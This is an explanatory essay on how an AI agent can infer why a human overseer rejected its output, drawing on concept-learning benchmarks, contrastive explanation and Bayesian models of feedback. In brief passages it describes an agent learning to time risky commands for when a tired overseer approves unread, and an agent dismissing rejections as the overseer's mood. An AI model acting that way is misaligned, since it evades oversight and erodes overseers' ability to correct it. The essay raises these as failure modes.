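In the main test, a model gets one image that belongs to an unknown concept and between one and five that don't. The images show animals that vary in shape, texture and pattern, such as a horse with snake scales and the patches of a cow. One of these three attributes defines the concept. The model then classifies eight new images one at a time, two of which belong. The test has 1,809 such tasks. The score is the average of the model's accuracy on images that belong and its accuracy on images that don't, so guessing gives 0.5.

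Ogata and colleagues compared several instructions. The basic one gives only the labelled images. Another adds the hints that the images vary in shape, texture and pattern, and that exactly one of these matters. Two others add no hints but tell the model to reason, one within a single answer and the other in separate steps. The researchers tested the commercial models with only the first two instructions because of the cost.

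| Model | No help | Both hints | Reasoning in one answer | Reasoning in separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.748 | 0.904 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.714 | 0.886 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.551 | 0.659 | 0.595 | 0.693 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.605 | 0.671 | 0.625 | 0.658 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.584 | 0.617 | 0.552 | 0.660 |

Even the best models did much better with the hints. Ogata and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to find the right hypothesis space by themselves. This is at least partly right, but the task is also ambiguous without the hints. Suppose the positive example is a feathered camel without markings, and the negative example is a pig that is otherwise the same. The concept could be "camel" or "feathered camel". The images that belong to the concept share only the defining attribute with the positive example, so "camel" includes all of them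 and "feathered camel" excludes them all. A model that accepted an image only if it fit every remaining candidate would reject every image that belongs and score 0.5. Without hints, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra scored well above that, so they evidently favored the simpler candidates.

Ogata and colleagues tested each hint separately on six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.631 when told only that a single hidden rule explained the labels. Naming the three attributes raised its score to 0.656, but saying that only one property mattered lowered it to 0.593. Both hints, given separately, helped Qwen3-VL-32B, but the smaller models didn't benefit from either. So part of the difficulty for the two larger models was knowing which features to consider. Nobody has run this comparison on the commercial models, so it isn't clear how much each hint contributed to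 their improvement of about 16 points.

The benchmark also tests how much near misses help. In some tasks, each negative image is a near miss that differs from the positive one only in the defining attribute, so a single image rules out both other attributes. In the rest, each negative image rules out only one attribute, and the model has to combine two images. With both hints, the evidence is equally conclusive in either case, but Gemma 4 31B scored 0.711 with near misses and 0.621 without them. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.896 and 0.874, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.906 and 0.902.

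Misreading the images only partly explains why the smaller models have trouble combining evidence. When Gemma 4 31B got a correct written description of every image, it scored 0.954 with near misses but only 0.717 without them. A simple program that eliminates candidates gets everything right in both cases. Nearly all the open-weight models could apply the correct rule almost perfectly once told what it was, which is a good argument for overseers to state their reasons. The strongest models seem to have mostly overcome the trouble with combining evidence, at least with three attributes and a handful of examples, but an agent's history of rejections may be much longer and concern many more features.

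Ogata and colleagues' Hypothesize–Eliminate–Apply procedure, which splits the reasoning into separate steps, comes closest to Mitchell's method. The model describes the images and proposes up to five rules. In separate calls, it then answers yes or no to whether each rule holds for each image, and it applies the best-fitting rule to the new image. All three of the larger open-weight models scored higher with this procedure than when asked for the same kind of reasoning in one answer, by up to 10.8 points, and two of them scored higher than they did with the hints. Some of the gain may come from the additional computation, since the procedure uses many more calls.

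Unlike a version space, it keeps only the rule that fits the most examples, so one wrong label doesn't automatically eliminate the correct rule. But when several rules fit equally well, it still keeps only one, so the agent can't see that they give different answers for the next case and that it should ask.

A second set of tasks uses photographs of 297 recently described species, whose names the models are unlikely to have learned. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975 when the negative examples and the other species in the test came from the same phylum but different classes, and 0.757 when they came from the same genus. More closely related negative examples rule out more candidates, but the remaining differences are subtle and often have no name. Reasoning in separate steps hardly helped in the same-genus tests, probably because eliminating candidates can't reveal a feature the model hasn't detected.

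In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) studied a task where corrections continue until the learner gets it right. A language model must work out a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings, such as all strings that start with "a" and end with any number of "b"s. A program compares each guess with the correct expression and returns counterexamples, strings that the guess wrongly includes or leaves out. For comparison, the researchers also gave the same model randomly chosen strings with correct labels.

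On the hardest expressions in a simple notation, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, succeeded in 3.2% of runs with random examples and 23.8% with counterexamples. When it also had to reflect on its previous error and repair any guess that contradicted an earlier example, it succeeded in 38.1%. In a richer notation, closer to what programmers use, the three rates were 38.9%, 68.5% and 74.1%. With the full procedure, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 85.7% of the hardest expressions in the simple notation.

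The repair step was necessary because the model often proposed expressions that didn't fit the examples it was given. Unlike candidate elimination, an agent that merely has its past rejections in its context can make this mistake. Without the repair step, success on expressions of medium difficulty fell from 85.7% to 66.7%, though the size of the drop is uncertain because each figure comes from only 21 runs. Another variant, in which the model proposed ten expressions at once and kept the best, did no better than a single guess without repair, so having more candidates evidently doesn't help much if the model isn't made to revise them.

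Success on the medium expressions rose from 47.6% to 85.7% when the program could return counterexamples as patterns instead of single strings. One pattern, such as "S", any digit, and then "#run", stood for many strings with the same fault. An overseer does something similar by writing "no prices to anyone outside the company" instead of deleting one email.

In this experiment, Liu and colleagues' program reported both kinds of error, including strings that the model had wrongly left out. An agent at work gets less information, because an overseer can only reject what the agent produces. A rejection can therefore never show the agent that it has been too strict.

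## What the rejected output is compared with

So far, the obvious comparison for each deleted draft has been the first email the overseer accepted. After a few weeks at work, the email agent could also compare a deleted draft with its other emails, with the overseer's own emails, or with writing nothing, and each comparison may suggest a different reason for the deletion. Philosophers who study explanation call the alternative in each comparison the foil.

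### Why this rather than that

In an apocryphal story, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the story in 1981 to show that a why-question can be ambiguous. In the version retold in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018), the priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than leading a good life, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than other businesses. His answer is true but doesn't tell the priest what he wanted to know.

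Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. To know which question someone is asking, we need to know its contrast class, the alternatives the asker has in mind. Van Fraassen's example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The asker may wonder why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. "He was hungry" answers the first question but not the second, and it answers the third only if Satan wasn't hungry.

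The question "Why did the overseer reject this email?" and the standing instruction in Claude Code to think about why the user denied a tool call are ambiguous in the same way.

### The difference condition

Once the agent has a foil, it needs to know what counts as an answer. Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition, which requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

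Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates the idea with Smith, who contracted paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain, and Jones, who did not. P is Smith's paresis, Q would be Jones's paresis, and not-Q is Jones's not having it, so the history of not-Q is Jones's medical history. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones had none, Smith's syphilis explains why he, rather than Jones, contracted paresis. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

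Only a small share of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. A doctor who knows that Smith had syphilis therefore can't explain why he developed paresis when most such patients don't, but can fully explain why he developed it and Jones, who didn't have syphilis, did not. An agent is often in a similar position. It may be able to explain why the overseer deleted this draft and sent last week's, but not predict which of next week's drafts the overseer will delete.

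The philosopher David Lewis had earlier proposed a test that ignores the foil's history, requiring only a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. For example, he explained why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford by citing his invitation from Monash. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass this test, because it would not have brought him to Oxford, but it would not explain his choice. An email agent makes the same mistake if it attributes a deletion to the price in the draft without checking whether the foil email also quoted one.

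A foil also saves work, because an explanation doesn't have to cover anything the two cases share, including similarities nobody has noticed. This is why a near miss is a good foil. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Lipton's warning that when fact and foil have very different histories, "we do not know where to begin to answer the question".

Lipton's last example is a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of the causes of the smoke would be little help to the owner, because many of them also make the car run normally, and removing one might stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, the overseer would have kept a payment reminder that didn't ask for money, but such a reminder would be useless.

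### How people pick a comparison

People asking for an explanation rarely state the foil, and people giving one rarely list all the causes. Miller credits Germund Hesslow with the first clear definition of how people choose which causes to give. Hesslow argues that an explanation always accounts for a difference between an object and a set of comparison objects, and that the choice of comparison objects determines which causes are relevant. For example, bad wiring may explain why a barn caught fire when similar barns never did, but the only explanation for why it burned that day and not the day before may be that someone left a lamp on.

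When nobody says what something is being compared with, people tend to compare it with the normal case. This is the central claim of the abnormal conditions model, which Hilton and Slugoski tested in two experiments in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986). Hilton explains it with a train crash in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991). The train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. Trains with that load usually travel at that speed without crashing, so people call the bent rail the cause and treat the speed and the load as background.

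In one experiment, participants read that Sally bought something at a supermarket, that almost everyone who goes there buys something, that Sally does so at almost every other supermarket, and that she almost always has in the past. They concluded that there was nothing special about Sally, the shop or the occasion. Other participants read that Ralph tripped over Linda while dancing, along with facts that followed the same pattern, such as that almost everyone trips over Linda. They concluded that there was something special about both Ralph and Linda. Participants already knew that most people buy things in supermarkets and that most dancers stay on their feet.

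A language model's general knowledge can also mislead it about what is normal for a particular overseer. Suppose the overseer deletes a curt draft email that quotes a price. A model trained on millions of polite business emails may find the curtness abnormal and conclude that it caused the rejection, even though this overseer writes curt emails every day. The agent should compare the draft with emails that people in this office have sent, since only those show what is normal there.

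An overseer's comment is also selective. *Attribution in Conversational Context* reports experiments in which speakers explained the same event differently depending on what they thought the listener already knew. An overseer who writes "this has a price in it" probably assumes the agent knows the rule about prices, but the agent may not.

Miller's survey brought this research to AI, and the first major finding it lists is that explanations are contrastive. Miller wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to people the way people explain things to each other. After a rejection the roles are reversed, since the agent has to explain the person's decision, but a good explanation still depends on the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but not when it is turning on the air conditioning, because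 the heat would explain that equally well. Miller suggests that a system may have to infer an unstated foil, for example from what would have been normal.

### Where an agent can find the foil

When an overseer edits a draft and sends it, the edited version is the foil, and a language model can describe how the two versions differ. The edited version may still fall short of what the overseer wanted, because someone in a hurry may fix only the worst fault.

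A replacement that the overseer writes from scratch is also a foil. It is harder than an edit to compare with the draft, but it shows what the overseer would do without the draft as a starting point. A second attempt by the agent becomes a foil only if the overseer accepts it.

After a bare "no", the agent has to choose a foil to compare the rejected output with, and it can easily choose one the overseer didn't have in mind. Suppose an agent drafts a reminder about an invoice that is three days overdue, and the draft mentions a late fee. The overseer deletes it without comment. The agent has two earlier emails for comparison. One is the overseer's usual reminder, which also goes out after three days but doesn't mention a fee. The other is a reminder the agent wrote last month, which mentioned the fee and which the overseer sent, but that invoice was thirty days overdue. The emails are otherwise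 alike.

| Foil | What sets the deleted draft apart | Lesson | Next invoice three days overdue | Next invoice thirty days overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer's usual reminder | It mentions a late fee | Never mention the fee | Send a reminder without the fee | Send a reminder without the fee |
| The agent's reminder from last month | It comes after only three days | Wait longer before reminding anyone | Send nothing yet | Send a reminder with the fee |

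Each lesson fits the comparison it came from, but the other foil contradicts it. The overseer did accept a mention of the fee last month, and does send reminders after three days. Together, the two foils suggest that the overseer probably objects to mentioning a fee so early. The agent would have missed this if it had used only last month's reminder, because that reminder and the rejected email both mention the fee, so the comparison treats it as background. Hilton's account also allows that shared conditions can be necessary for the outcome. An agent therefore shouldn't conclude that a feature is always harmless just because an accepted email had it.

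A third foil is sending nothing. The customer may have phoned that morning to say the payment was on its way, in which case the overseer would have deleted any reminder, however tactful. Comparing texts can't reveal this, but the overseer's next action might. If they send their own reminder an hour later, they evidently didn't want silence.

The same applies to the denied push. If the user approved an identical command yesterday, the difference must lie outside the command, perhaps in the release freeze that began overnight. Agents may tend to overlook such reasons. Miller describes work by Cimpian and Salomon, who argue that people prefer to explain things by their inherent features because outside circumstances come to mind less easily. When asked why spiders are scary, people mention the legs rather than a parent who was afraid of them. An agent that can see a command but not the team's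 calendar would probably look for the fault in the command.

If the agent asks the overseer, it can put the foil into the question. "Would you send this without the late fee?" is easier to answer than "Why did you delete this?", and if the overseer says yes, the agent learns that removing the fee would be enough. A question with fixed options is riskier because it can presuppose that one of them is right. Van Fraassen's example is asking someone whether they wore the black hat or the white one yesterday, when they may have worn neither. An agent that asks whether the problem was the fee or the tone should make it easy for the overseer to answer "neither".

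### Several differences at once

Lipton admits that there is usually more than one causal difference between a fact and its foil, and leaves open which ones an explanation should cite. Gijsbers gives an example in which the list of differences has no natural end. A colleague falls past an office window, and the question is why he isn't safely inside. The differences include that he jumped from the roof, that he was suicidal, that he never got help because he distrusted doctors, and that no angel caught him.

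Logic alone doesn't shorten the explanation. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) translates Lipton's condition into description logics, formal languages for stating facts and rules about categories. The contrastive explanation then consists of everything that appears in the explanation of the fact or the foil, but not in both. The paper concludes that this may not be enough to explain the difference and proposes two further properties a good contrast should have.

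In practice, an agent can respond by comparing the rejected output with more foils. In the invoice example, the second comparison exposed the error in the first. The agent can also treat differences that are unusual for this overseer as more likely reasons, as people do with the bent rail, although an unusual feature may be a coincidence. Neither method guarantees a single answer, but they reduce the list to a few candidate reasons that the agent still has to weigh against each other.

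### Whether the contrast is needed at all

Some philosophers doubt that foils add anything. According to Temple and Carroll, explaining why P rather than Q just means explaining why P happened and why Q did not. If they are right, an agent would lose nothing by studying the deletion and the acceptance separately, without comparing them.

Lipton replies that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. He went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Gijsbers gives the example of a man who is sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. This may explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but it certainly doesn't explain why he is stabbing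 himself.

Christopher Hitchcock keeps the reduction by treating an explanation of why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* as an explanation of why he saw *Jumpers*, given that he saw one or the other. Gijsbers concludes that the two camps can agree, because a contrastive explanation is part of a full one, and a full one would have to cover every possible contrast, which nobody can do in practice. This seems right, and it gives the agent good reason to use foils, since it will only ever get partial explanations.

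In Hitchcock's version, explaining a choice within a preference pair also assumes that the overseer was going to pick one of the two drafts. Given that assumption, a draft's shorter length may explain why the overseer picked it. But the overseer might have rejected both drafts if that had been an option. Gijsbers makes the same point about voters, who can prefer one candidate to another and loathe both.

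### What caused the rejection and what justifies it

A more serious limit is that the difference condition concerns causes, while the reason behind a rejection also includes a principle. Comparing emails may show that the overseer objects to mentioning a late fee after three days, but not why. The overseer may want to stay on good terms with customers, or may be following a contract that allows a fee only after thirty days.

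In a story by van Fraassen, a guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow over the terrace. The owner gives the cause, which is the tower's height and the course of the sun. A housemaid gives the purpose, saying that the owner built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace every evening. To learn the principle behind a rejection, an agent has to ask about purpose, such as what the overseer was trying to protect.

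The cause of a rejection can also be entirely different from its justification. For example, an overseer might delete a draft at six on a Friday evening that they would have sent on Monday morning. The hour satisfies the difference condition, because it caused the deletion and has no counterpart in the history of Monday's accepted emails. But the overseer would hardly defend it as a standard. Later, they might say that the draft was too long, which could be a good reason to reject it even if it didn't prompt the deletion. Miller draws this distinction for AI systems, noting that a justification explains why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how anyone reached it.

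People may not neatly separate what made a difference from what should have. In an experiment by McCloy and Byrne that Miller describes, participants read about a man who made several stops on his way home. They were more likely to name an inappropriate stop, such as one for a burger, as the cause of what followed, so norms influence which cause people select. Woodward (2026) argues in *What Explains Causal Selection* that this doesn't threaten the objectivity of causal claims in general, because selecting a cause is only one kind of causal judgment. Whether the late fee made a difference is a factual question that the agent can test by offering the same email without the fee, but the overseer decides whether the fee should matter.

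The agent could also ignore justification and predict only what the overseer will accept. In the Friday example this would do little harm, since the agent would learn to hold its drafts until Monday. But if the same overseer, when tired, approves risky commands without reading them, the agent will learn to propose those commands late in the day. It would get fewer rejections, but the overseer would object to the habit as soon as they noticed it.

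## Weighing the candidate reasons

After the agent compares a rejected email with several others, the remaining reasons are rarely equally likely, and candidate elimination can't rank them. If the agent instead gives each reason a probability, it can act on the most likely one, keep considering the others, and recover from a mistaken verdict.

### Bayes' rule for reasons

Under Bayes' rule, a candidate gains weight in proportion to how likely the overseer would have been to reject this output if that candidate were the true reason:

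P(reason | rejection) ∝ P(rejection | reason) × P(reason)

P(reason) is the prior, the probability the agent gave the candidate before the rejection. P(rejection | reason) is the likelihood. The agent multiplies the two for each candidate, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the resulting posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose the overseer deletes an informal email that no colleague has read. The email went to an existing customer and quoted no price. The agent knows that the overseer requires exactly one of the four features. It assigns a prior probability of 0.3 to a colleague's reading, 0.3 to formality, and 0.4 to the other two combined. It estimates that an overseer who requires a colleague's reading rejects 95% of unread emails, while one who requires formality rejects only 30% of informal ones. Any overseer rejects 2% of faultless emails by accident.

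| Required feature | Prior | Chance of this rejection | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's reading | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.744 |
| Formality | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| Existing customer or no price | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.021 |

The first two candidates had equal priors, so the gap between them comes entirely from how strictly overseers enforce the rules about formality and the colleague's reading. The candidate in the last row had the highest prior but lost nearly all of that probability, because the email met both of those requirements and could have been rejected only by accident.

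Suppose the overseer's true standard is that the colleague has read the email, but the overseer then absent-mindedly sends an otherwise faultless one the colleague hasn't read. Unlike candidate elimination, this method can recover from the mistake. The probability of the true reason falls from 0.74 to 0.13, and one more rejection of such an email raises it to 0.88.

Habitual approval also weakens acceptances as evidence far more than rejections. If the overseer looks at only one draft in ten and sends the rest unseen, the probability of rejection under each candidate reason falls to a tenth of its former value. The ratios between these probabilities stay the same, and so do the posteriors after a rejection. But if this overseer had sent the unread, informal email, the probability of the colleague's reading would have dropped only from 0.3 to 0.28, compared with 0.02 for an attentive overseer.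 A denial from a Claude Code user who approves nearly everything is therefore still good evidence, even though that user's approvals are not.

### What else the overseer could have done

The weak point of this calculation is the column of likelihoods, which the agent has to get from somewhere. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to derive them. Their work comes from robotics, where researchers had developed separate methods for learning from demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and other human behavior. Jeon and colleagues treat each of these as a choice among options, even when nobody has listed the options. People tend to choose the option that leads to the better result, but not every time:

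P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*′)))

Here *C* is the set of options, *c* is the one the person chose, and the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. The function ψ, called the grounding, maps each option to the robot behavior it leads to. The reward function *r*, which the robot is learning, gives the value of that behavior to the person. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. If β is very large, the person always picks the best option, and the robot is back to eliminating candidates, because each choice rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better.

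If a person presses a robot's off switch, the robot stays where it is, and if they do nothing, it finishes what it started. The robot can infer from a press that the person would probably rather it stay put than finish. Similarly, a denied push is evidence that the user would rather have no push than this one, but it doesn't show which other action the user would have liked.

The rejection rates in the email example fit this model. With β = 1, they imply that an overseer who requires a colleague to read each email first values an unread email 2.9 points below sending nothing. An overseer who requires formality values an informal email 0.8 points above sending nothing, and a faultless email is worth 3.9 points more than sending nothing. The second overseer dislikes informal emails but sends most of them because the alternative is no email.

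That alternative may be the wrong one. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore model a punishment as a choice of the behavior the person expected over the behavior that occurred. If the email overseer compares the informal draft with the faultless one they expected, the chance of rejection rises from 30% to 95%. The posteriors become 0.38 for the colleague's reading, 0.36 for formality and 0.25 for the rest, which is close to where the agent started. (The last figure is unrealistically high because the formula gives a 50% chance of rejection when the two emails are equally good.) So an agent that assumes the wrong alternative can also misjudge how much it has learned from a rejection. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may get an implicit set of options wrong because it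 never observes that set.

If overseers do judge drafts against what they expect from the agent, they may also start rejecting drafts they would have sent a month ago, simply because the agent has improved since. An agent that ignores this would look for a new rule when the old one still holds.

The kind of feedback an overseer chooses can also be evidence. An overseer who minded only the informal tone could have fixed the greeting and sent the email, but no edit can make up for a missing review. The deletion therefore favors the colleague's reading a little further. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type the meta-choice. Inferring a reason from it requires assuming that the person considered the other types, and someone in a hurry may delete a draft because deleting takes one click.

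The agent combines several reactions by multiplying their likelihoods, which is valid only if the reactions are independent given the reason. If the overseer deletes three drafts within a minute while irritated, those deletions should count for less than three made on different days.

### Examples that someone chose in order to teach

In the calculation so far, the overseer only reacts to the email the agent wrote. An overseer who is training the agent might also choose the examples, and that choice would then be evidence about the reason for a rejection.

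*How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) compares three assumptions a learner can make about a negative example, such as an unacceptable email, including weak and strong sampling. Under weak sampling, the example came up regardless of the standard, so it only rules out candidate standards that would accept it. Under strong sampling, someone set out to show an unacceptable case and picked one at random. If there are *n* possible cases and a candidate standard accepts |*h*| of them, each case it rejects has a 1/(*n* − |*h*|) chance of being picked.

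A human rejects an email whose only fault is that it quotes a price. Four yes-or-no features define 16 kinds of email. A standard that forbids only prices rejects 8 of them, while one that requires all four features to be acceptable rejects 15. Both standards reject this email, so under weak sampling the rejection favors neither. Under strong sampling, the email's probability is 1/8 with the first standard and 1/15 with the second, so the rejection favors the more lenient standard by nearly two to one.

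The third assumption is that a helpful person picked the example to get the standard across. Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman developed this idea for teaching, and Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021), in *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, summarize it: the teacher provides the examples that maximize the learner's chance of inferring the right concept, and the learner assumes as much. In the version that Voorspoels and colleagues use,

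P(example | standard) ∝ P(standard | example)

so the teacher is more likely to give an example the more strongly it would lead the learner to the right standard. The definition is circular, because the learner's conclusions depend on the teacher's choices and the other way round. Voorspoels and colleagues go round the circle once, starting from strong sampling.

Their experiments show that people reason in roughly this way. In the first, 175 psychology students read invented facts, such as that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain, and judged how likely the same was to be true of a related case, such as Nirvana's music. Their average estimate was 35%. It rose to 54% when they also read that something unrelated, such as the sound of a falling rock, lacked the property. If only classical music had the effect, a helpful person would have mentioned a closer counterexample, such as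 Metallica. A second experiment, with 79 students and facts about animals, found a smaller effect in the same direction.

The third experiment, with 200 participants, tested whether the assumption of a helpful source was responsible for the effect. In half the conditions, participants were told that people in an earlier study had judged the negative example to be helpful. In the others, participants drew it from 49 face-down cards. The effect appeared with the helpful source (0.41 standard deviations) and nearly disappeared with the cards (0.07). The practice and filler questions also differed, to make each story believable, so the wording about the source may not explain the whole difference. But *Accentuate the negative* found a similar pattern in 98 children aged three to five. Negative evidence led them to generalize more only when they heard that the experimenter had selected the evidence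 deliberately.

This kind of inference can be dangerous because it can lead an agent to treat the rejection of one action as permission for others. Suppose an overseer has approved one email to a customer and then rejects a post on the company's public account. The overseer was reacting to a post the agent happened to write, so the rejection shows nothing about whether emails to suppliers or journalists are acceptable. The agent could reasonably conclude that emails in general are fine if the overseer had instead chosen the post to teach it where the limit lies.

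### Punishments as messages

Even when nobody chose the example, the overseer chose how to react to it. The agent can treat a rejection as a penalty and look for whatever behavior brings the fewest penalties, or treat it as a sign of what the overseer wants. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) designed a task in which agents that learn in these two ways end up behaving differently.

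The task was to teach a cartoon dog to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Suppose the owner gives the dog a biscuit for every step toward the house. The dog learns the route if it takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it learns to walk back and forth along the path and never enters the house. Ho and colleagues call this loop a positive reward cycle. A teacher who thinks the dog is trying to maximize biscuits should avoid creating such a cycle, for example by punishing backward steps enough to cancel out the biscuits.

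In the first experiment, 39 participants each judged 24 single steps by different dogs, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The feedback from 36 of them created at least one positive reward cycle, even by their own estimates of how a dog would weigh a scolding against praise. The result was nearly the same when the scale offered only physical treatment (36 of 40 participants) or only words (35 of 40), so people also use shocks and treats to communicate.

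In a second set of experiments, participants trained one dog that the researchers had programmed to improve. After two days of perfect performance, the dog still earned a net reward for walking a six-step loop back to its starting point. After seven perfect days, the loop's net reward was no longer distinguishable from zero, although participants still rewarded the individual correct steps. This result is weaker support because a teacher who was slowly correcting the incentives would produce much the same pattern.

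Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, add that people failed to teach Ho's path to reward-maximizing learning programs, but found it much easier to teach programs that read feedback as signals. For their own experiment, they recruited 791 people to train simulated dogs that differed in how fast they learned and how much they valued future rewards. A perfect teacher would need 11 steps on average to train any of these dogs. People did best with fast learners that cared little about future rewards. These dogs treat each reward as feedback on the step they have just taken, so they behave much like learners that read signals.

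Ho and colleagues' participants also differed in how they used feedback, which affects the likelihoods. Fifteen of the 39 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and so were marking what was allowed. The remaining eight followed other patterns. An approval can therefore mean "this is what I wanted" from one overseer and "I have no objection" from another. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built learning programs that account for such differences in strategy, including trainers whose lack of feedback is itself informative.

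If a punishment works by communicating something, it shouldn't have to hurt. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which people expected harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, provided that they communicated something, and sometimes preferred them. People also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected it to teach less when the message was hard to work out. Much of this evidence is about what people expect to work, which may differ from what does. Still, it fits the agent's situation well, because a denial doesn't harm the agent and is useful for what the agent can infer from it.

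### Learning a preference instead of a list of verdicts

An agent could read each rejection as a message and still learn only whether each kind of output is acceptable. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also infer the preference behind such judgments.

One study used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything after a rejection. Participants responded to offers on behalf of a "Teacher". After each decision, they learned which response the Teacher would have preferred and how fair the Teacher considered the offer. The splits ranged from 90:10 against the Teacher to 10:90 in the Teacher's favor. For 100 participants, the Teacher tended to reject only offers that gave the Teacher too little.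 Another 100 had a Teacher who also tended to reject offers that were too generous, which people rarely do in this game.

Both groups learned to follow their Teacher. Zhang and colleagues then compared seven models of how participants learned. In the simplest learning models, a participant learns separately for each split whether to accept or reject it. In the model that fit best, the participant keeps two running estimates, one of how much the Teacher minds getting less than the other player ("envy") and one of how much the Teacher minds getting more ("guilt"). A rejected 30:70 split raises the estimate of guilt, which also changes what the participant expects for 10:90. This model fit better than one that simply applied what was learned about each split to similar splits.

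The participants also adopted the preference themselves. When they later played for themselves, the second group's rejection rate for offers in their own favor had risen 10 percentage points more than the first group's for 30:70 splits and 15 points more for 10:90 splits.

This is good evidence that people can use verdicts to infer a reason that covers other cases. But the task made this easy because the offers differed in only one respect, two numbers were enough to describe the Teacher, and feedback came after every decision. By contrast, a user who denies a push gives only one verdict, on a command that differs from other commands in dozens of ways.

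### Judging the overseer along with the output

People who see a punishment learn about whoever imposed it as well as about the punished act. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) measured both kinds of learning. Participants read about invented societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and can take away all, half or none of that person's "jats". Before and after learning the authority's decision, participants rated how wrong the act was and rated the authority's concern for justice, bias against the person, and selfishness.

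Radkani and colleagues model an observer who works backward from a punishment, using a theory of how authorities decide. The theory assumes that an authority weighs the benefits and drawbacks to itself, the harm to the person punished, and how well the punishment fits the wrongness of the act. The observer uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the act and the authority's motives together, so what the observer learns about one depends on prior beliefs about the other.

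The first study, with 358 participants, supported this. When participants knew nothing about the act and believed that the authority cared about justice, they rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. The effect was about half as large when the authority didn't particularly care about justice. When participants already knew that the act was harmless, they learned little about it from the punishment and concluded instead that the authority was unjust and biased.

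Two more studies, with 535 and 361 participants, varied the relationship between the authority and the person, and what the authority stood to gain. Participants learned more about the act when an ally punished it than when a competitor did, though in one of the two conditions this result fell just short of significance. With its settings fixed from the first study, the model also predicted these results better than simpler models did. By the same logic, a denial from a user who nearly always approves should be stronger evidence about the action than one from a user who denies half of all requests.

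The email calculation can include the overseer's state in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the overseer was clearing out the drafts folder and would have deleted anything. The posterior for the colleague's reading then falls from 0.74 to 0.57, and there is a 39% chance that the deletion had nothing to do with the email. Allowing for this possibility makes the agent more cautious about inventing rules, but it also lets an agent that is confident in its work attribute every rejection to the overseer's mood.

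More rejections may not fix this. In a fourth study, participants saw the same authority punish daxing harshly on four consecutive days. Those who began by believing that daxing was wrong and those who knew only that the authority was just ended up agreeing about both the act and the authority. But participants who began by believing that daxing was harmless still differed from the first group by 2 points on the act, and had come to differ by 1.7 points on whether the authority was just. The model reproduces this split with observers who update rationally. An agent that is sure its pushes are harmless could likewise conclude from four denials that its user is unreasonable. To prevent this, the agent's prior has to assign a meaningful probability to its output being wrong.

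### How "don't" turns into "forbidden"

A comment such as "don't push to main" narrows down which feature the overseer objected to, but not whether the overseer is giving advice or prohibiting the action. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) found that people tend to infer a prohibition, and that this tendency grows as the message passes from one person to the next.

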